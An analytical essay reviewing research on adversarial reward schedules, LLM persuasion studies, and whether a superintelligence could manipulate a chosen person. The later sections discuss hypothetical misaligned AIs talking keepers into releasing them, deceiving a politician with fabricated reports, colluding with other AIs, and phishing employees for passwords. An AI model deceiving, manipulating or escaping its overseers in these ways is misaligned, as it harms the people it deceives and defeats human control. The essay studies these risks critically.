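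Each correction must also act on what matters and be strong enough to cancel the error. Attempts to control the weather failed on both counts. According to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, the mathematician John von Neumann and the engineer Vladimir Zworykin asked the US government in the mid-1940s to fund weather forecasting as a step toward weather control. In 1947, a team from Project Cirrus dropped 80 kilograms of dry ice on a hurricane that forecasters expected to stay at sea. The storm turned 130 degrees and hit Georgia, though it might have done so without the ice. A later program, Project Stormfury, ran for decades without success. Forecasts have improved greatly since then, but nobody can yet steer a hurricane.

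A system that is sensitive to small disturbances can still be hard to control, because the controller has to know which disturbance leads where and deliver it in time. This applies to the brain, since nobody can correct the activity of individual neurons every few milliseconds. But a manipulator who cares only about what a person does doesn't need such fine control.

A controller can also change the conditions instead of making repeated small corrections. One expert quoted by The Transmitter notes that the weather may be beyond precise control, yet people build houses and heat them. Another points out that changing the fixed settings of a famous chaotic model of the atmosphere can eliminate the chaos. Neural noise may determine whether a man picks soup or salad for lunch, but a cafeteria can remove that choice by serving only soup.

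### An adversary trained on other people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a program could steer people it had never met. In their main task, players repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiley face if the choice earned a reward or a sad face if it didn't. The program's goal was to make players prefer one of the squares, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply pay people to choose the target. The researchers built the program, which they call an adversary, in three steps:

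1. They trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. The network learned to predict a player's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
2. They had the adversary play against this network many times. It earned a point whenever the network chose the target, and gradually learned which rewards produced the most points.
3. They tested the adversary on 157 new people. The network followed each player's choices and rewards and passed a summary to the adversary, which then placed the next rewards.

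The new players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without any bias. The simulated players the adversary had trained on chose it 76.4% of the time.

The adversary relied mostly on timing. Players saw only the result for the square they had chosen, so the adversary placed the target's rewards when players were likely to choose the target, and used up the other square's rewards when players were unlikely to notice. For example, some players tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary would then put a reward on the square they had just left. This required forecasts that were better than chance, but not certain. A wrong guess showed the player one reward on the other square, and the adversary could then make the target more rewarding for a while to draw the player back.

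The network had only ten internal units, according to *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, but this rough model of people was enough to produce a sizable bias. Most of that bias disappeared when the adversary faced a different kind of player than the one it was trained on. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a simple rule that raises or lowers the value of an option after each result, got simulated human players to choose the target only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on human choices managed just 55.2% against Q-learning.

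A second task tested an open-loop adversary, which received no information about how the player was responding. In each of 350 rounds, players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols. Using data from 770 earlier players, it learned to place more of them toward the end, when people made more mistakes. The 139 new players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, though Dezfouli and colleagues argue that such a simple task leaves little to exploit. The two tasks are too different to show how much of the first adversary's success came from feedback.

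The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, began with generous repayments, cut them once investors trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. Another version, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, reduced the gap between them, so the same method can steer people toward a fair result as well as an exploitative one.

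### Choice engineering

The game with two squares came from Ohad Dan and Yonatan Loewenstein, who used it for a public competition. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) distinguishes choice architecture, which relies on psychological rules of thumb, from choice engineering, which uses a mathematical model to calculate the best way to influence someone. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to distribute 25 rewards for each option over 100 rounds. In simulations with players who followed Q-learning, a schedule optimized for Q-learning led them to the target 64% of the time, compared with 55% for a schedule based on intuition and 53% for one optimized for the wrong model. A precise calculation based on a false model can therefore be worse than a rule of thumb.

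The competition tested the entries on more than 3,000 people. The best of the schedules fixed in advance used a model called CATIE, which combines several tendencies, such as following trends and repeating earlier choices. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), that schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or intuition.

But the overall winner used no mathematical model of the player. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes its rule, which was based on the idea that people like regularity. At first, every second choice of the target earned a reward, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. The pattern stopped if a player tried the other option and resumed only after the player returned to the target. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time,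 about five percentage points more than with the best fixed schedule. In this game, a rule that reacted to each player's choices, though based on a crude theory, worked better than a fixed schedule built with a good model.

*Attractor Inversion*, a later study by George, Iyer and colleagues, examined how such adversaries work. It found that the rewards changed both individual choices and the preference toward which players drifted when they weren't being rewarded. Players' behavior beforehand predicted their susceptibility with a correlation of −0.60, which leaves at least 64% of the variance in susceptibility unexplained. The roughly 36% of players who resisted the manipulation tended to have begun with almost no preference.

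### How much does it help a persuader to know the individual?

Conversation offers many more ways to influence someone than a choice between two squares does. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports short live debates in which people argued with either another person or the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic personal information about the participant. Without that information, its advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that the information helped, but a significant advantage in only one condition doesn't prove that the two conditions differ.

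*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test, which found only a small benefit. In it, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants, who rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. The table shows how many points several changes added to the average shift in opinion on a 0–100 scale.

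| Change | Added shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model rates most persuasive (leading commercial models) | 0.6 |
| The same, for weaker open models | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9–3.6 |

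Several ways of using personal information, including the person's stated reasons for their opinion, each added at most one point. A better general instruction helped about five times as much as personal information did.

However, the profiles were shallow, and even a model without one could respond to what the person wrote. Part of the benefit of conversation may therefore come from feedback, though a conversation also delivers more material than a short message. The second model in the table was an attempt to make better use of this feedback. At every turn, it compared at least 12 possible replies and predicted how much each would change the person's mind. Although it was trained on more than 56,000 conversations, it added little to the persuasiveness of the best models.

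Personalization can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies. A persuader who isn't sure what a person is like may therefore do better with a generic appeal.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of closed-loop steering with body signals, but it is very small. It had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue with a chatbot. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size at every turn. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of those conversations and 26% of the others. But the chatbot was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone when it received the signals, and it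 didn't get this instruction in the other conversations. It also asked fewer questions when it had the signals and instruction, and a more assertive style may have been enough to persuade people. Giving the chatbot another person's heart rate would help show whether the signals themselves mattered.

### Volume instead of insight

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. Newer models have since been more persuasive than experts in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that talking to an AI shifted people's opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for elite debaters, several of them world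 champions. None of the 275 human persuaders in that paper's first two studies was reliably better than the AI.

This advantage seems to come more from volume than from insight into the person. The AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Making more claims may help because the other person is more likely to come across one that appeals to them. If so, the AI didn't need to predict which argument would work.

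Providing a lot of information worked less well for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. The most effective strategy, letting the model choose among techniques during the conversation, raised signing by 23.7 points. The best single technique, helping people plan exactly how they would act, raised it by 21.2 points, so adapting the tactics to the conversation added only a few points at most.

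In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model changed both beliefs and behavior, but using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently make it more successful. The results also differed by country and topic, so even an average effect may not carry over to a new setting.

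### Means that need little prediction

The simplest way to influence someone without predicting them is to change their options or incentives. A company that closes its Boston office can know that no employee will work there next month without having a psychological profile of each one. Akbulut and colleagues use "coercion" for forcibly restricting someone's choices, and distinguish it from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. Coercion is better at preventing an act than at producing one. Closing the office doesn't determine who will move to Chicago and who will resign.

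A large incentive can steer a person even when it is unclear what they would otherwise do. In the simple model of noisy choice, where the noise has size $\sigma$, someone who would choose an option 60% of the time will choose it 99% of the time if a bonus makes it more attractive by about $2.1\sigma$. A bonus worth $4\sigma$ raises the chance to at least 99% for anyone who started at 5% or more. Whoever offers it can be nearly certain of the result without knowing whether the person's original chance was 5% or 60%. But it is hard to know what a bonus is worth to a particular person. Some people would refuse any sum to betray a friend, and others would become suspicious of an offer that seemed too good.

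Smaller changes to how options appear are much less reliable. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are subtle changes intended to guide people's choices. The estimated average effect was only 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for unpublished studies.

Another way to steer people is to control the information they see. In the game with two squares, players ended up preferring the target partly because they weren't shown the results for both squares, so they never saw the rewards they were missing. Advice can be used similarly. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems and an AI assistant to discuss them with. Some assistants had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option. In financial problems, people using these assistants switched to a harmful option about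 60% of the time, compared with 28% (according to the paper's results section) or 36% (according to its abstract) for people using a neutral assistant. In emotional problems, such as conflicts with other people, the figures were about 42% and 13%.

Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics didn't increase the number of harmful switches. More than three-quarters of participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful. The participants had no real money or relationships at stake, so they may have been easier to sway than in their own lives. But people also have trouble spotting false information in other settings. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt lied to.

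People trying to influence others can also choose susceptible targets. A fraudster who sends 10,000 emails doesn't have to predict who will fall for them, because the victims identify themselves by replying. If one person in 1,000 replies, the fraudster has ten victims. Political campaigns can similarly focus on people who already agree with them. In the petition experiments, the effect on signing occurred mainly among people who already supported the cause, while the effect on opinions occurred mainly among those who didn't. Choosing susceptible targets doesn't help someone who needs one particular person to act.

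A manipulator with a fixed target can still try repeatedly. Someone who ignores an appeal about money today may respond to one about their children next week. The manipulator learns a little from each failure, but the target also gets another chance to notice the manipulation.

### Average effects and control over one person

An average effect on a group does not establish control over each of its members. If players choose the target 70% of the time on average, each might have a 70% chance of choosing it every round, or 70% of them might always choose it while the rest never do. The results of the choice engineering competition fell between these extremes. The figures that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report imply a standard deviation between players of about 17 percentage points. If the results follow a bell curve, roughly one player in eight chose the target less than half the time, even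 though the winning algorithm responded to each player's choices.

The petition result has the same limitation. The conversations persuaded at least about one person in five to sign, but the average doesn't show who those people were or whether the conversations put others off. Likewise, in the contest with expert persuaders, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. That is a large shift for a conversation of about 15 minutes, but the other 52% still didn't support the policy.

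Influence also has to last until the person acts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A persuader may therefore have to keep returning.

Feedback is most useful when the target makes many small decisions and the manipulator can see the results. A con artist can build trust over weeks, repair mistakes, and ask for the money only when the victim seems ready. But feedback corrects an error only after it happens, so it doesn't help when a single error is final. A campaigner can adjust an argument until a voter promises her support, but can't see or correct what she does in the voting booth.

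## Could a superintelligence manipulate a chosen person with near certainty?

Some writers on AI risk think that a sufficiently capable AI could find words or events that would make a given person do almost anything. The best-known statement of this view is from 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, discussed a proposal to keep an advanced AI on a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its programmers. He wrote that a mind faster and better than a human one could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He argued that even a programmer who had resolved to say no would not be safe, because the AI would make them want to say yes. In his later essay *Shut up and do the impossible*, he no longer says "probably". "Humans are not secure systems", he writes, and a superintelligence will simply persuade its keeper to let it out.

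Some similar-sounding claims are weaker. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expects AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". But a persuader can be better than every human and still fail often, as the AI that beat champion debaters still did. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues only that AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. An AI could persuade most people by succeeding with 60% of them, which is far less reliable than a 99% chance of persuading a chosen person.

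### What evidence supports the strong claim?

Much of the argument that a superintelligence could manipulate a chosen person with near certainty is an analogy with computer security. An attacker looks for any input that puts a computer in a state its designers never intended. If a brain is also a physical system that turns inputs into actions, some odd input might produce the desired act without giving the person a reason to do it, and a superintelligence could search through far more possibilities than a person. Security researchers have also done things that most people would have called impossible. One team recovered a secret key from a phone by filming the power light of speakers plugged into the same USB hub.

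But researchers can practice such an attack on as many identical phones as they like, whereas there is only one of a particular woman, and nobody can reset her after a failed attempt. Even if the right words exist for every person, the AI still has to find them and get the person to hear them.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's interests. The comparison illustrates how large a gap in ability could be, but four-year-olds often refuse to put on their shoes when an adult asks. When it matters, adults tend to pick the child up, which is control over surroundings rather than persuasion.

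Other proponents point to con artists and cult leaders. Each fails with most people, but different people fall for different ones, so an AI that combined their talents might succeed with far more. It would succeed with nearly everyone only if hardly anyone can resist all of them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds cases of people who became deluded while talking with chatbots and wrecked their lives. These cases show that some people are very vulnerable, but not that a person chosen in advance would be.

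In informal role-plays, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and twice talked a volunteer into releasing him. These role-plays are weak evidence because the conversations remain secret and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal".

### The objection from chaos

The researchers at AI Impacts begin with a story they have heard but never found in print. In the story, a confined AI says something that makes a programmer use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the idea ridiculous because the plan will at some point depend on something chaotic, whose outcome no amount of intelligence can predict.

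The objection seems decisive against this particular story. A change in tone is a tiny influence among the many others on the next person's day, and the AI can't correct the course of events once the programmer has left.

AI Impacts also considers a more practical method, in which a superintelligence simulates a person's brain, tries many messages on the simulation, and sends the one that worked best. It argues that this method is impossible if nobody can simulate a particular brain. It also thinks that chaos would make people harder to fool with adversarial inputs, which are images or texts designed to trigger a specific wrong response. Heninger and Johnson, who wrote the study, say more cautiously in their introduction that unpredictability might make it harder to gain "precise, long-term control" over someone.

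The cautious version is easier to defend, because a simulation that accurately estimated how likely a person was to respond in different ways could help a manipulator choose a message, even if it soon diverged from what the person actually did. No one knows whether any simulation could estimate those probabilities accurately for a real person. Today's digital twins capture so little of what distinguishes one person from another that they would hardly help a manipulator tailor a message to an individual.

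AI Impacts proposed studying the most effective brainwashing that humans have achieved on each other, and thought that even a superintelligence might not do much better. It had not done the study by 2023. The study would probably reveal more about the effects of captivity than about persuasion through words, since brainwashers often control when their victims sleep and whom they see.

### Plans that avoid unpredictable steps

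Some readers of Heninger and Johnson's introduction replied that a sensible planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable. For example, an AI that wanted a man to miss a meeting could search for a remark at breakfast that would make him dawdle, but the remark's effect would depend on his exact state of mind. Changing the time in his calendar would probably work in almost any state of mind. AI Impacts partly agrees, noting that any intelligent planner has reason to reduce the chaos around it, because plans are easier to make in a predictable world.

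This reply is weaker when the goal is an act by one particular person. An AI that needs electricity can buy it from any willing supplier, but an AI that needs a certain official's signature has to get it from her. It has to find a way to influence her that works whatever mood she is in, and there may not be one.

Another reply is that chaos doesn't stop an AI from outcompeting people, because it can win by planning better than its rivals even if it can't predict everything. Humans live in the same chaotic world and still reached the moon, so chaos doesn't defeat every ambitious plan.

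AI Impacts accepts much of this. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, for which even the best planners rely on rules of thumb, and that people assisted by narrow AI could therefore compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts considers that conclusion unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. But a superintelligence could outcompete people without being able to control a chosen person.

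### Chains, attempts and targets

Suppose that a plan needs ten reactions in a row, each of which the AI can bring about 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the plan, its chance of success is

$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$$

To succeed 99% of the time, the AI would need each step to work 99.9% of the time. It can reach that rate if it can see when a step has failed and try each step up to three times, with the same 90% chance of success each time. The plan in the story about the programmer's tone of voice gives the AI no chance to detect and retry a failed step.

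Repeated attempts can also help with a single decision. If each appeal has a 20% chance of persuading a woman, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 appeals succeeds is

$$1-0.8^{20}\approx 0.99$$

A 20% success rate can describe very different populations. In one, everyone might have a 20% chance of yielding to each appeal. In another, three people in ten might never yield, while each of the other seven has a 29% chance. One round of appeals would persuade about 20% of people in either population. After 20 rounds, 99% of the first population would have yielded but only 70% of the second, and further appeals would not persuade the rest. A manipulator therefore could not be nearly certain of persuading someone from the second population without knowing that the person was among the seven in ten who can be persuaded.

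In that population, there is about a 70% chance that someone who has resisted five appeals would never yield. A superintelligence might recognize such people in advance and avoid them, but this wouldn't help if it needed one of them. The appeals are also unlikely to be independent, because a woman who has turned down five requests for money probably has a reason that applies to the sixth, and may have become suspicious.

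An AI that can choose its targets has a much easier task. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power could cast a wide net and concentrate on the people who make progress on its behalf. If it approaches 50 people and has an independent 5% chance with each, its chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

With 90 targets, the chance of manipulating at least one rises to 99%. This could be enough for an AI that needs any one employee's password. But the chance of success with each person is still 5%, so if only one person can authorize what the AI wants, targeting the others helps only if they have influence over that person.

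The essay also predicts that the heads of AI companies will be among the first targets, and that they will be easier to manipulate than most people because they tend to think well of what they have built. This claim is about chosen people, but the evidence for it consists of impressions of their characters.

### Which acts, and under what conditions?

The strong claim covers everything from getting a person to open an email to getting them to kill a friend. The table separates some of these cases. Its middle column gives judgments, because nobody has tested a superintelligence in any of these cases.

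| Case | Is near certainty plausible? | Premise that carries the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A trivial act soon, such as opening a message | Often | The person has no reason to refuse, and the AI can try again |
| A trivial act at an exact moment, or weeks after the last contact | Only if it is already routine | Chance events and forgetting intervene, and the AI can't correct for them |
| A costly act after one conversation with a stranger, such as handing over savings | No | Some people would refuse whatever the stranger said |
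| The same act after months of contact | For some people, but unknown for a chosen one | How many people would never yield, even to an adviser they trust |
| An act that would be sensible if certain false information were true | Yes, if the AI controls nearly everything the person sees | The person finds no independent evidence |
| An act against firm values, when the person knows what it is | Unlikely | No experience the AI can arrange would change those values in time |
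| A costly act when the person can consult others, delay or leave | Much less than without these options | The person uses them, and the AI doesn't influence the people consulted |

Control over information is probably the most promising route to near certainty, because it requires little knowledge of the individual. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI tries to make her distrust a longtime adviser. After she ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, so she now takes its advice seriously. Over a month, she hears from her chief of staff that the adviser is often absent, reads a fabricated report about his record and gets many emails, some of them fake. When she asks the AI for the case in his favor, it gives her the weakest arguments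 it can find.

If all this evidence were real, most sensible people in her position would stop relying on the adviser. The AI therefore only has to know what a reasonable person would do, not what is peculiar about her. But it has to maintain the deception for a month. The politician might ask the adviser where he has been, and a convincing answer could undo much of the AI's work.

Deception can also get around firm values. A nurse who would never knowingly harm a patient may give the wrong drug if someone has altered the patient's record. Getting her to give a drug she knows is poison would be far harder. People sometimes abandon their deepest values, but that doesn't show that an AI could make a chosen person do so on demand. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* itself notes that religions have found adults hard to convert, and that most have grown more through births, conquest and adoption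 by rulers. It suggests that an AI could target children instead, but that would take years and wouldn't help the AI manipulate a particular adult.

Months of contact allow an AI to earn a person's trust and repair its mistakes, but they also give the person more chances to talk to a skeptical friend. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's introduction suggested that if control requires constant corrections, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear a person's mind. A retreat would probably work better against an influence that needs constant renewal than against a false belief that the person has no reason to question. It would also come too late if the person had already done what the manipulator wanted, such as transferring money.

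The rules Yudkowsky proposed for later role-plays remove most of these protections. The person guarding the AI must keep talking for the agreed time and may not actually consult friends. If they ask for a week to think, the AI's player can declare that the week has passed. These rules suit a test of whether words alone can sway someone who has to listen, but most people in real life can take time to think before deciding.

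People can also refuse without winning the argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that people often keep their moral and political views even when they can't answer the arguments against them. It suggests that people may become more stubborn and skeptical as AI gets better at arguing for any position. Stubbornness protects people less when they don't realize anyone is trying to persuade them, as in the case of the politician. It can even help a manipulator who knows that their target tends to do the opposite of what an AI recommends.

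Independent advice would be a better defense, but it may become harder to find if everyone consults the same AI. A second AI could expose the first one's lies if it had the motive and the opportunity. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* recommends arranging for this, though it warns that the two AIs might collude or that people might dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake. It also recommends against giving copies of one AI a large shared memory across a government, because this would help them coordinate their stories.

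### What current models can tell us

Experiments with current models have already shown that AI can be more persuasive than the best human persuaders. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and experts, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The AI was more persuasive on all ten policy issues.

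However, differences in skill produced fairly small differences in persuasion. On a 100-point scale of agreement, ordinary internet workers shifted opinions by an average of 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9, elite debaters who had practiced against the AI by 9.7, and the AI by about 14. If a superintelligence were as far above current models as they are above ordinary people, and persuasion kept rising at this rate, it would still be far from able to make everyone agree. There is no strong reason to expect the rate to stay the same, though, because nobody can measure how far above people a superintelligence would be.

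The apparent source of the AI's advantage, the number of checkable claims it makes per conversation, also has diminishing returns. This number accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between the 13 groups that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, but each extra claim was associated with a smaller gain than the last. Limiting the AI to human speed and length cut its claims from about 37 to 12 and its effect by about 4 points. If tripling the number of claims always adds 4 points, the next 4 points would take about 110 claims and the 4 after that more than 300, which nobody could absorb in a quarter of an hour. A superintelligence would need a different method, such as choosing the one claim that matters most to the listener. Current models have gained little from personal information, but this may be because they can't yet use it well.

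The experiments also test only the easier part of the strong claim. In one of them, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The donations were real behavior, but giving away part of a small bonus is little evidence of whether someone could be persuaded to hand over their savings or betray a friend.

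The AI in these studies worked under severe restrictions too. It typically had about 15 minutes of text conversation with a stranger, and no control over what the person saw or did afterwards. Its failure to reach 99% is therefore weak evidence about what an AI could do if it advised someone for years and managed their messages and money. However, all the participants had volunteered. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who wouldn't choose such conversations may respond differently, and that an AI may not always be able to reach its targets.

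Greater capability wouldn't remove every cause of failure. An AI can't predict what a man will do if he decides by rolling a die, unless it can foresee or influence the roll. If he also refuses to read its messages, the AI has to work through his surroundings or other people, and each person it adds to the plan might also refuse.
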